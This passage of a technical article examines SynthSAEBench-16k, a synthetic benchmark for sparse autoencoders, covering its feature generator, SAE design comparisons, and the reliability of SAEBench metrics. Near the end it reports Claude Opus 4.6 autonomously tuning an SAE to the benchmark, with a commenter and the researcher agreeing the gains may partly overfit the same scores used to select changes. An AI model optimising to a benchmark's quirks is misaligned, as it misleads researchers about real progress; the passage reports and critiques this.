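The sum over the other siblings is the expected number of competitors when the parent is on. Here it is 3 × 0.27 = 0.81, so the factor is 1.81. The child's sampling probability becomes 0.27 × 1.81 ≈ 0.49, and its threshold is close to zero.

The correction is approximate. With four children at 0.49 each, at least one passes its threshold in 93% of samples where the root is on. Exactly one survives each time, so each child fires in about 2.3% of all samples, below its target of 2.65%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the formula assumes siblings fire independently and ignores interactions between levels.

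For many trees, no correction could bring every feature to its target frequency. At most one sibling can fire at a time, so four siblings together can't fire more often than their parent. But the power law is so shallow that their targets often add up to more than the parent's. For example, the root at rank 128 has a target of 3.3%, and its four children have targets of about 1.3% each, or 5.3% in all. The software's documentation, Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, warns that full compensation may be impossible, especially with mutually exclusive children.

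### Where the L0 of 34 comes from

This limit explains why the probabilities add up to 59 but the average L0 is 34. Suppose the generator assigns ranks level by level, so that the 128 most common features are the roots, the next 512 are their children, and so on. Applying the corrections as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe them then gives:

| Position | Ranks | Target firings per sample | Actual firings per sample |
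|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | 1–128 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Children | 129–640 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| Grandchildren | 641–2,688 | 16.0 | 7.3 |
| Great-grandchildren | 2,689–10,880 | 20.6 | 7.1 |
| Outside the trees | 10,881–16,384 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| All features | | 59 | 34 |

The calculation gives an L0 of about 34 for all features and about 25 for the 4,096 most frequent. Both match the documented values, so the level-by-level order and the shifted power law are probably right.

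The great-grandchildren fire only about a third as often as intended. The rarest of them fires in roughly 0.045% of samples instead of 0.12%. This tail is still mild compared with the one in Korznikov and colleagues' long-tailed data. Over the 200 million training samples that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend, the rarest great-grandchild would fire about 90,000 times, while the rarest feature in Korznikov and colleagues' data would fire only about 600 times.

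The overfull targets have another effect, which matters more for absorption. In about 100 of the 128 trees, the root fires without any of its children in less than 2% of its firings, and the children almost never fire without a grandchild. An SAE trained on the benchmark could often replace a separate latent for the root with four latents that each combine the root with one child. In the small dataset that Chanin and colleagues used to demonstrate absorption, the parent fired alone 80% of the time, so a separate latent for it was useful. Variation in the features' strengths still gives some evidence that root and child are separate features, but the benchmark is a much harsher test of whether an SAE finds parents than the small dataset.

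Features also activate in groups. An average sample has about eight active trees, and each contributes between three and four features, usually one from every level. The number of active features therefore varies across samples with a standard deviation of about 10, compared with just under 6 if the same features fired independently.

### One sample

Suppose the root at rank 16 has a threshold of 1.29 and gets a draw of 1.60, so it switches on. Its four children have thresholds of about 0.03 and get draws of 0.40, −0.70, 1.10 and −0.20, so the first and third pass. A feature at rank 12,000, outside the trees, gets a draw of 0.90 but stays off because it fires in only 0.1% of samples and has a threshold of 3.08.

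The generator next draws a strength of 5.6 for the root (whose mean is 5.0), 4.7 for the first child and 5.2 for the third. Because the root is on, both children could stay on, but they are mutually exclusive, and the generator randomly keeps the third. It sets the first child to zero and then, at the next level, all of that child's descendants, even those that passed their thresholds.

The surviving child then takes on some of the root's extra strength: 5.2 × 5.6/5.0 = 5.8. If one of its children survives with a draw of 4.8, the grandchild's strength becomes about 4.8 × 5.8/5.0 ≈ 5.6. A great-grandchild with a draw of 4.6 ends up at about 5.2. The tree has 85 features but contributes only four terms to the activation:

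5.6 f_root + 5.8 f_child + 5.6 f_grandchild + 5.2 f_great-grandchild

The sum also includes terms from the other active trees and unattached features, plus the bias. If the root's draw had been 1.20, all 85 features would have been off, regardless of its descendants' draws.

Scaling a child feature's strength by its parent's reflects the intuition that when "dog" is unusually strong, "golden retriever" should be too. Dividing by the parent's mean keeps the child's average strength about the same. The scaling is optional in the software, and without it a child's strength would be unrelated to its parent's.

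### Twenty-five shared factors

A full correlation matrix for 16,384 features has about 268 million entries, which take up about a gigabyte at four bytes each. For a million features it would take about four terabytes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid storing it by building the correlations from 25 shared factors. Each feature has 25 fixed loadings Aᵢₖ, and its draw in each sample is

gᵢ = Aᵢ₁ε₁ + … + Aᵢ,₂₅ε₂₅ + √δᵢ·ηᵢ

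The 25 numbers εₖ are standard normal draws shared by all the features in the sample, while ηᵢ is specific to feature i. The weight δᵢ is 1 minus the sum of the feature's squared loadings, which gives gᵢ a variance of 1. Two features tend to fire together more often than chance if their loadings are similar, and less often if their loadings have opposite signs.

The generator stores about 410,000 loadings instead of 268 million correlations, a reduction by a factor of about 650. The work per sample falls by the same factor because it grows with the number of features times 25 instead of the number of features squared.

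The loadings are normal draws multiplied by the correlation scale s, which is 0.1. On average, the factors account for 25 × 0.1² = 25% of the variance of gᵢ. The correlation between two features' draws is the sum of 25 products of loadings. It averages zero across pairs, with a standard deviation of

s²√25 = 0.01 × 5 = 0.05

Even a Gaussian correlation of 0.05 noticeably changes how often two features fire together, because firing depends on the far tail of the distribution, where small correlations have larger effects. If two independent features each fire in 1% of samples, they fire together in 100 of every million. A correlation of 0.05 raises this to about 141, and a correlation of −0.05 lowers it to about 69. For features that fire in 0.1% of samples, a correlation of 0.05 raises joint firing by about 72%, and for features that fire in 5%, by about 23%.

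Even so, the hierarchy affects which features fire together far more than the correlations do. If a parent fires in 1% of samples, it and its child fire together 100 times as often as they would by chance, and mutually exclusive siblings never fire together. The phi coefficient is about 0.46 for the root at rank 16 and one of its children, but only about 0.004 for the two correlated 1% features.

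The example with 1% features also overstates how much the factors matter in much of the benchmark. If the ranks run level by level, every feature that fires in about 1% of samples is a child or grandchild. Most of these features have such a high sampling probability that their own draw matters little, so whether they fire depends mostly on their root. Roots fire in at least 3% of samples, and the same correlation has less effect at these higher frequencies. The factors have the most effect on features outside the trees, because those features are rare and have no parent.

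In SynthSAEBench-16k, every feature is weakly correlated with nearly every other, and the only tight groups are the trees. Clarke and colleagues found a different pattern in language models, where a small share of latents formed clusters.

### A ceiling on the correlations

Raising the scale can't make typical correlations much stronger. If a feature's squared loadings added up to more than 1, δᵢ would be negative and its square root undefined. The software therefore keeps every δᵢ at 0.01 or more. When even one feature breaks this limit, it multiplies all the loadings by

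√(0.99 / largest sum of squared loadings)

One extreme feature therefore shrinks the correlations of all the others. Among 16,384 features with 25 loadings each, the largest sum of squares is typically about 63s². At the benchmark's scale that is 0.63, so the rule does not apply. It starts to apply when s reaches about 0.125. Beyond that point the rescaling cancels any further increase, and the typical correlation stays at

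5 × 0.99/63 ≈ 0.08

At this ceiling, two features that each fire in 1% of samples fire together about 1.7 times as often as they would by chance. Changing the number of factors doesn't raise the ceiling much either. It is about 0.08 with 10 factors and 0.06 with 100.

This affects an experiment in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the scale from 0 to 0.25. They plot the results against a root-mean-square correlation that reaches at least 0.2, which their rescaling rule would not allow. The axis may instead show the scale. If so, all the settings above 0.125 had about the same correlations, and the experiment covers a much narrower range of correlations than it seems to.

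Stronger correlations require a different matrix. The software has another function that sets correlations pair by pair, but it needs the full matrix, so it suits small datasets better than large ones. In Decode Research's example with 16 features, 30% of pairs are uncorrelated and the rest have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 in magnitude, mostly positive.

### Measuring superposition

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the directions overlap by finding each feature's closest neighbour and averaging the results:

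ρ_mm = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ |fᵢ · fⱼ|

The score, the mean max absolute cosine similarity, is 0 if all directions are perpendicular. For SynthSAEBench-16k it is about 0.15.

Random directions would score about the same. If F(t) is the probability that two random directions have an absolute cosine of at most t, the expected score is

∫₀¹ [1 − F(t)^(N−1)] dt

This gives 0.149 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. The simpler approximation √(ln N/D) gives 0.11, which is too inaccurate for the comparisons below.

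The orthogonalisation therefore can't have changed much. It minimises the sum of squared cosines over all pairs of features, and random directions are already close to the minimum. For N unit vectors in D dimensions, the sum is at least N²/D − N, and random directions average N(N − 1)/D. For the benchmark, the difference is less than 5%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried many combinations of N and D and found that orthogonalisation lowered ρ_mm by 10–20%, with larger reductions for fewer features and fewer dimensions.

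They also found that the score depends much more on the number of dimensions, D, than on the number of features, N. It falls roughly as 1/√D and rises very slowly with N. With 262,144 features in 4,096 dimensions, or 64 per dimension, it stayed below 0.08 after orthogonalisation. By the exact formula, a million features in 768 dimensions would score about 0.18, not far above the benchmark's 0.15.

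A billion random feature directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would score about 0.13. The benchmark's 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions score slightly higher, so by this measure they overlap at least as much.

ρ_mm depends only on the directions, but the difficulty of separating features also depends on how many are active. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' threshold of 2k·ln(m/k) dimensions is about 420 for the benchmark, or 55% of the 768 available. For a billion features in Gemma with 34 active, the threshold would be about 1,170 dimensions, which makes the space roughly as crowded as the benchmark's. With 160 active, the L0 of Korznikov and colleagues' Gemma SAEs, it would be about 5,000, far more dimensions than the space has, although ρ_mm is 0.13 in both cases.

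The standard deviation of interference in the benchmark is about 1.0, or a fifth of a typical feature's strength. That fraction is smaller than in Choi and colleagues' data, where it was nearly a third, and less than half of what it was in Korznikov and colleagues' data.

### Speed and scale

The generator produces about 300,000 samples per second on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, so the recommended 200 million samples take about 11 minutes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that training an SAE on them takes 15 to 20 minutes on the same kind of processor. Storing the samples instead would require about 600 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

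With fewer than 1,000 features, the speed doubles to about 600,000 samples per second. With a million, it drops to 7,000, and 100 million samples take about four hours. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose 16,384 as a compromise. The slow growth of ρ_mm supports the choice, since adding features would slow generation a lot and increase the overlap only slightly. More features would, however, give an SAE many more directions to learn, which was enough to make recovery fail in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

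The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that one latent per feature would be unrealistic, because SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has true features, and nobody knows the true number. The SAEs in Korznikov et al. and Choi et al. had the advantage of one latent per feature.

### Settings matched to a model and settings chosen by judgement

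Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched one property of the activations, their length, to a real network. The average length is 28 with a standard deviation of 5, roughly the same as at layer 10 of Pythia-160m, which also has 768 dimensions. The average follows from the other settings. Thirty-four nearly perpendicular features with an average strength of about 4.8 give a length of √34 × 4.8 ≈ 28, and the bias would raise it to about 30.

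This match constrains the other settings very little. Many other combinations would give the same length, such as a hundred active features with an average strength of 2.8. The length also doesn't determine how often the features fire or which ones fire together.

The remaining settings are judgements. Measured latents support the Zipfian shape, but the exponent, the two limits, the number and depth of the trees and the strength of the correlations don't come from measurements of a model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how to set the number of features or the levels of correlation, hierarchy and superposition. Making all siblings mutually exclusive is an especially strong assumption. It suits dog breeds, but "verb" and "first word of a sentence" could be siblings under a more general feature, and a token can easily be both.

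In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a later post about using an AI model to redesign SAEs, the benchmark's makers write that they intentionally made the benchmark hard for SAEs by including known challenges such as hierarchical features. If the hierarchy is stricter than a real model's, an SAE design could fail on the benchmark and still work well on the model, so the benchmark may not be the lower-bound test they describe.

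## What SynthSAEBench-16k showed about autoencoders and their metrics

The SAEs that best reconstruct SynthSAEBench-16k's activations aren't the ones that best recover its features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on the benchmark: ReLU with an L1 penalty, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, and Matching Pursuit, which selects its latents one at a time. Every SAE had the recommended 4,096 latents and 200 million training samples. They trained each design at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per value. L0 can't be set directly in the L1 and JumpReLU designs, so a controller adjusted their sparsity penalties during training until they reached the target L0.

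An ideal SAE of this size would have an L0 of about 25, because that is how many of the 4,096 most frequent features are active in an average sample. The table gives the results at that L0, except for the last column, which gives F1 at an L0 of 20.

| Design | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance | F1 at L0 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.779 | 0.86 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.795 | 0.82 |
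| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.792 | 0.82 |
| L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.58 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.835 | 0.44 |

The Matryoshka SAE has the best F1 and MCC but the second-lowest explained variance. Matching Pursuit has the highest explained variance and the lowest F1. The differences between designs aren't due to chance, since the standard deviation between seeds is at most 0.004 for F1 and 0.0004 for explained variance.

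The Matryoshka SAE's low explained variance isn't really a defect, because an SAE with 4,096 latents has to leave out 12,288 features. Those features account for about 24% of the variance, by a rough calculation from the generator's settings, so an SAE that returned the 4,096 most frequent features with exactly the right strengths would have an explained variance of only about 0.76. An SAE can score well above that, as Matching Pursuit does, only by using its latents to reconstruct features they don't represent.

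### How secure is the Matryoshka SAE's lead?

The size of the Matryoshka SAE's innermost group may have helped it. The group has 128 latents, one for each tree in the benchmark, so it has room for every root and nothing else. Someone training an SAE on a language model wouldn't know what size to choose. Training with other group sizes would show how much this matters.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also improved the Matryoshka SAE by giving each group of latents its own auxiliary loss. BatchTopK SAEs usually have an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the whole SAE missed. In a Matryoshka SAE, a dead latent in an inner group should instead be trained to reconstruct what that group missed, which is a much larger error. The change produced better SAEs with fewer dead latents, especially at low L0. Some dead latents remained, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the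 Matryoshka SAE's weakness at low L0 to them. At an L0 of 20, its MCC falls to 0.746, slightly below BatchTopK's 0.753.

The ranking was almost the opposite when Korznikov and colleagues ran the benchmark with their own settings. TopK, which isn't among the five designs in the table, had the best MMCS, and Matryoshka had the worst. However, their SAEs probably had many more than 4,096 latents. MMCS averages over all 16,384 features, so even 4,096 perfect latents would score only about 0.35, and TopK scored 0.83 with 100 active latents. Both rankings may be right for their own settings, in which case neither design is best in general.

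### Precision, recall and supervised probes

In all five designs, a higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision. If 25 of the features that an SAE represents are active in a sample and 45 latents fire, at most 25 of the 45 can be right, so precision is at most 0.56. If only 15 latents fire, they can detect at most 15 of the 25 features, so recall is at most 0.6. The highest possible F1 is then 0.71 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. These limits are approximate because they apply to all firings pooled together, whereas the benchmark averages F1 over latents.

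BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs have a clearly higher F1 at an L0 of 20 than at 25, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to absorption. If a single latent covered both the root and its child in each of the eight or so active trees, 17 latents could replace 25. An SAE that had to use 25 would then activate eight extra latents, which could only add false positives. Matryoshka SAEs absorb less, and their F1 is highest at an L0 of about 25 to 30.

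No SAE in the experiment came close to supervised probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew 2 million activations and trained a logistic regression for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using the true firings as labels. They tuned each probe's threshold separately. On held-out activations, the probes had an average precision of 0.980, a recall of 0.968 and an F1 of 0.974.

The probes show that a simple encoder could detect these features from the activations. Like a probe, a JumpReLU latent compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold, so an SAE's encoder could contain all 4,096 probes. Most of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 must therefore come from how SAEs learn their weights without labels, not from the form of the encoder.

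### Matching Pursuit, step by step

A Matching Pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) has no encoder weights. It starts with the whole activation as the remainder r and repeats these steps k times:

1. Take the dot product of r with every decoder direction, and select the latent with the largest result.
2. Add that result to the latent's value.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution from the remainder: r ← r − (d·r)d, where d is the latent's direction.

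If the SAE selects the same latent twice, the two values add up. Training minimises the squared length of the final remainder.

The example with three features in a plane shows why this could be an improvement. With f₁ at strength 2 and f₂ at strength 1, the activation was (1.5, 0.87), and a simple encoder missed f₂. Matching Pursuit first selects f₁ with a value of 1.5, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.87). The dot product of f₂ with this remainder is 0.75, so the second step selects f₂. Matching Pursuit therefore finds both active features, though it gives them values that are too low, and only a sixteenth of the activation's squared length remains.

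That example assumes the SAE already has the right directions. On the benchmark, MP-SAEs learned worse directions than every design except L1. Their uniqueness of 0.83 means about a sixth of their latents duplicated another latent's best match. Their one clear advantage was that they never had dead latents.

### More overlap, better reconstruction

To find out what MP-SAEs were learning instead, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping all 16,384 features. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more. The absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.11 in 1,536 dimensions and 0.26 in 256. All the SAEs had an L0 of 25. Smaller SAEs need less training, so the number of training samples ranged from about 100 million to 300 million.

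As the overlap grew, explained variance fell for the other four designs. It rose for MP-SAEs, even though their MCC and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAEs overfit the overlap, using accidental similarities between directions to reconstruct activations without learning the features. They suggest this could be why the simple encoders of ordinary SAEs are so hard to outperform.

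The earlier step-by-step search with random directions shows how this is possible. With 4,096 directions in 25 groups, it explains about 11% of an activation's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, about 21% in 768 and about 52% in 256. With fewer dimensions, a step-by-step search can reconstruct more of the activation from directions unrelated to the features. A one-pass encoder can't do this nearly as well.

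The wider suggestion that more expressive encoders tend to overfit needs qualifying. BeFOND also infers its latents by repeated updates. Vafaii and colleagues tested it with 4,096 latents over the same range of dimensions, and its MCC was higher throughout than those of BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs. Its MCC declined only modestly as overlap grew, and it had no dead latents. Removing the interactions through which overlapping latents suppress one another made recovery worse, especially at high overlap.

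So repeated inference can help on the same data on which Matching Pursuit fails. One important difference is that Matching Pursuit never removes a latent it has selected, while BeFOND keeps revising all of its latents and can drop one that looked right at first if it finds a better explanation. But BeFOND also uses a different learning rule, so this difference may not be the decisive one.

### Changing the synthetic data

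Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the comparison with other changes to the generator, mostly at an L0 of 25. Usually, the Matryoshka SAE still had the best MCC and F1, and Matching Pursuit still had the best reconstruction.

Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance for every SAE design except Matryoshka, which had more dead latents. They also slightly lowered F1 and had a mixed effect on MCC. The higher explained variance and lower F1 fit the earlier finding that SAEs can reconstruct better by mixing correlated features. But the effect was small, probably because these correlations are much weaker than the hierarchy. Changing the number of shared factors from 1 to 100 made almost no difference.

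When every feature's firing probability was multiplied by the same factor and the SAEs' L0 was changed in proportion, the SAEs' ranking stayed broadly the same. As more features and latents became active, explained variance rose for MP-SAEs but not for the others.

When every feature had the same standard deviation of firing strength, raising it from 0.5 to 10 improved MCC and lowered F1 for every SAE. SynthSAEBench attributes this to occasional very strong firings, which make a feature's direction easier to learn, and to weak firings, which are hard to distinguish from interference. The L1 SAE, which does badly on the standard benchmark, had the best MCC at the high end of this range, for unknown reasons.

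In the most extreme setting, strengths have a mean of about 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, so roughly a third of the draws are negative, and the generator sets them to zero. If the benchmark counts these as firings, as its definition implies, no detector can find them, and F1 has to fall however good the SAE is.

Another test used deeper trees, with two children per parent and six levels below the root. The 128 trees contain 16,256 of the 16,384 features. The ranking did not change. Because these trees also have 128 roots, the test can't rule out that the Matryoshka SAE benefits from the size of its innermost group.

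### Patterns known from language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five earlier results from SAEs trained on language models that also appear on the benchmark. Two involve SAEBench, a widely used suite of tests for language-model SAEs.

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction. Shi and colleagues note that they lead on five of its eight metrics among SAEs with about 65,000 latents.
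- MP-SAEs reconstruct very well but score poorly on SAEBench.
- SAE latents detect concepts less well than logistic regression does.
- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

The agreement is encouraging, especially for the first two results, because many synthetic datasets would not produce that ranking. But all five results were known before the benchmark existed, so none was a prediction that could have failed. The fourth follows almost entirely from arithmetic and would probably appear on almost any dataset. The first two also depend on the assumption that SAEBench scores measure the quality of an SAE, which SynthSAEBench-16k can be used to check.

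### Testing the tests

In May 2026, David Chanin used the benchmark this way in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* to test whether better SAEs get better scores. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, one for each combination of the five designs and seven L0 values between 15 and 45. For comparison, the study also included three deliberately damaged SAEs and an "oracle", whose decoder contains the 4,096 most frequent true directions and whose latents have exactly the right values.

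SAEBench's tests use concepts in text, so Chanin built synthetic versions of three of the tests, with features or combinations of features as the concepts.

**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. For a language model, the concept might be that a text is in French. The synthetic version has 92 tasks, such as detecting whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two features is. Each task selects the k most informative latents, trains a logistic regression on them and measures the regression's accuracy on new samples.

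**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** measures whether an SAE keeps related concepts separate, such as different professions. The synthetic version trains a probe for each feature in 60 groups of four siblings. It then zeroes the N latents that matter most to one probe. The score is the damage to that probe minus the average damage to the other three in its group.

**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** tests whether an SAE can remove a bias. For example, a probe for profession may partly detect gender if every doctor in its training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. The synthetic version uses a target feature T and a spurious feature S from different trees, and trains a probe for T on samples that contain either both features or neither. It then sets the N latents most associated with S to zero and measures how much of the probe's lost accuracy on balanced data this restores.

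Some of the sparse probing and TPP tasks use features outside the 4,096 most frequent, which the SAEs presumably don't represent. These tasks serve as a control, since a test of SAE quality shouldn't depend on such features. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC across the 35 trained SAEs. A value of 1 means the SAEs rank in the same order on both, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

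| Test | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single feature (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combination partly outside the SAE | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Sparse probing, single feature outside the SAE | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features outside the SAE | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

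Sparse probing does best, tracking MCC reasonably well except on the single-feature control tasks, where the two are nearly unrelated. Its main weakness here is that it saturates. When the probe uses 16 latents, almost all trained SAEs detect single features with more than 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79.

Sparse probing also doesn't test the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that every latent wrote the wrong direction, its sparse probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. Its TPP and SCR scores were close to zero, so those metrics can help identify a broken SAE, even though they are poor at ranking SAEs that work.

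TPP at its usual setting of N = 10 has no correlation with MCC, and its correlation with F1 is −0.69. It correlates better with MCC on features that the SAEs weren't supposed to represent, which suggests that TPP measures something about how features mix.

### A perfect SAE in twelfth place

SCR at N = 10 is not a reliable guide to improving SAEs, although its correlation of 0.65 in the table looks acceptable. The oracle, which is a perfect SAE, scores lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

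Shi and colleagues point out that the "perfect" oracle contains only 4,096 of the 16,384 features. That may explain its low score. In Chanin's example of an SCR task, S is feature 1,422. Its four children rank at about 5,800, so the oracle has no latents for them, yet one of the four is active in nearly every sample that contains S.

If the test leaves the unreconstructed part of the activation in place, the child remains after S is removed, and the probe can still use it to detect that S was present. A trained SAE may remove more of this evidence because hedging has mixed the children's directions into its latent for S. In that case, the same kind of error that lowers MCC would raise SCR. One could test this by adding the missing children to the oracle and checking whether its score rises.

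SCR's negative correlations at high N are less surprising. In these tasks, S is a single feature or a combination of two, but at N = 500 the test removes about an eighth of the SAE's latents. Most of those latents can have little to do with S. The cleaner the SAE is, the more unrelated information the test destroys. On a language model, where a concept may involve many features, a high N could make more sense.

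The probe's batch size also affects how well SCR correlates with MCC. SAEBench trains the probe on batches of 16 samples. In a run that included the oracle and the damaged SAEs, the correlation was 0.79 at that batch size and 0.54 with batches of 64.

### From +0.90 to −0.10

Chanin also tried three variants of the generator to check whether the results depend on this particular one. The table gives each test's rank correlation with MCC among trained SAEs.

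| Synthetic data | Trained SAEs | SCR, N = 10 | Sparse probing, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 35 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Strengths vary 2.5 times as much | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Features fire half as often | 5 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Features fire 1.5 times as often | 5 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* presents the swing in SCR's correlation from 0.90 to −0.10 between variants as one of SCR's main failures, and argues that the random choice of tasks can't explain it. But each variant has only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. If the true correlation were 0.65 in every variant, a group of five SAEs would still give −0.10 or less roughly 10% of the time. Sparse probing swings just as widely, from 0.00 to 1.00, and the paper attributes the zero to an irregular relation between MCC and L0. The variants are therefore weak evidence against SCR in particular,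 and better evidence that five SAEs are too few to judge a test.

The 35 SAEs and results from a real model provide stronger evidence against SCR and TPP. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and ran the tests at regular intervals. With N at 50 or more, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. At N = 10, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. TPP is also very noisy. When Chanin ran it five times on the same SAE at N = 10, the standard deviation was 39% of the average score, compared with 0.2% for a version of sparse probing with 113 tasks.

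Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, and the evidence supports this. The Matryoshka SAE's lead on language models doesn't depend only on those two metrics. Shi and colleagues note that it also does better on SAEBench's absorption test, which Chanin didn't examine, and on a disentanglement score that held up well in the checks on Gemma.

### An AI model tunes an SAE to the benchmark

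In the forum post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes running Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, in a loop with instructions to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k. In each round, Claude chose an idea, implemented it, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally added or removed ideas. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, about the same as the supervised probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

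The new SAE is a Matryoshka SAE with five changes:

- L0 starts high and falls to its target during training.
- The inner groups no longer receive gradients from one another's losses, only from their own and that of the full SAE.
- Before applying the nested losses, training sorts the latents by how often they fire, so a latent that learns a common feature moves to an inner group.
- The loss gives slightly more weight to samples that the SAE reconstructs badly.
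- The encoder makes a second pass to correct its first.

Claude adapted the second pass from LISTA, a 2010 method that trains a network to approximate the search for a sparse representation. The encoder first selects latents as usual and computes the reconstruction error. It then applies its weights to that error, adds 0.3 times the result to its original values, and selects the latents again. A single correction worked best. Using more than three corrections, or a learned weight instead of 0.3, raised explained variance but made the latents match the true features less well, as also happened with Matching Pursuit.

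Another researcher who had set AI agents the same task reported an F1 of 0.989, using a correction that needs no extra training. The comments on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* include the code. For each active latent j, it computes

sⱼ = dⱼ · (x − x̂) + zⱼ‖dⱼ‖²

The score sⱼ is the dot product of the latent's direction with what the other latents leave unexplained. The method switches the latent off if sⱼ is below a threshold. This removes about a third of the active latents. Most of those must have been false positives, since F1 rises so much.

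The score of 0.989 is higher than the probes' 0.974, so theirs isn't an upper limit. The correction discounts evidence that another active feature already explains, which neither a probe nor a one-pass encoder can do.

### A ceiling for the directions

One commenter found it odd that latents could fire at almost exactly the right times while MCC stayed well below 1. Chanin replied that a decoder for 4,096 latents, trained with the true feature activations in place of an encoder, had an MCC of only about 0.87. Chanin doubts that an SAE this narrow can do better without a new kind of reconstruction loss, which would make 0.84 close to the best possible.

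Hedging accounts for at least some of the ceiling. Suppose a feature f has a latent but its four children don't, and each child is active in a quarter of f's firings. The decoder direction with the smallest squared error is about f's direction plus a quarter of each child's, which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with f. About 1,700 of the 4,096 features are in this position. But that would lower the average only to about 0.96, so the ceiling must have other causes too.

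### Tuning to one dataset

Chanin suspects that some of the improvement is specific to SynthSAEBench-16k. A commenter objected that Claude chose its changes using the same scores that the post reports, and that an AI model can try so many ideas that some will appear to work by luck. Chanin agreed that this was probably happening to some extent.

The total F1 gain of 0.09 is too large to be luck, since the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.002 for the original Matryoshka SAE. The SAE also can't have memorised its training data, because the generator provides fresh samples. The more serious risk is that the changes suit this generator's particular frequencies, trees and strengths. For example, the weight of 0.3 in the encoder's second pass may be right only for this amount of interference.

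The first attempts on language models gave this worry some support. The second pass seemed to break the SAEs at a weight of 0.3, and at smaller weights Chanin couldn't distinguish any effect from noise in the SAEBench scores. Chanin estimated that testing a single change properly could easily cost more than $1,000. Sorting latents by frequency seemed almost certain to help, but Chanin hadn't proved that either.

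An easier first step would be to test the tuned SAE on other synthetic data. One commenter suggested varying the correlations and the power-law exponent to see whether the same SAE settings still worked, and Chanin planned to build a set of such models. Another commenter proposed asking a second Claude instance to search, within reasonable limits, for generator settings on which the new SAE fails.

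## What the datasets leave out, and whether their results carry over to language models

Synthetic datasets leave out many properties of real activations. An omission matters if it changes what an SAE learns, and it can make the synthetic data easier or harder than a language model's activations.

### Directions that reflect co-occurrence

Most generators draw feature directions at random, but Li and colleagues found that latents in Gemma 2 2B tend to have similar directions if they fire together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this similarity in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*.

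Their dataset, Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS), takes its correlations from real text. Each sample records which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. A small autoencoder compresses this record into fewer dimensions and reconstructs it. The words are the true features, and the network learns their directions. Its output for word i is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

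where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is its direction and bᵢ is a bias. The sum is the interference from other words. With random directions it would be noise, but if words that occur together have similar directions, it tends to be positive when word i is present. "December" then helps to reconstruct "Christmas". The network hardly reconstructs "Beatles" when that is the only word in the input, but it does better with the surrounding words in 81% of the test passages that contain it. When similar words appear without "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal.

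This arrangement also needs smaller weights. To filter out interference, a network needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If it relies on correlations instead, the sum can be as low as the number of dimensions, which is a tenth as much for 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions. Related words formed clusters when Prieto and colleagues used few dimensions or when they penalised large weights, as language-model training often does. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar progression in 2022. Their networks kept correlated features perpendicular when there was room, placed them close together when there was less, and merged them when there was too little.

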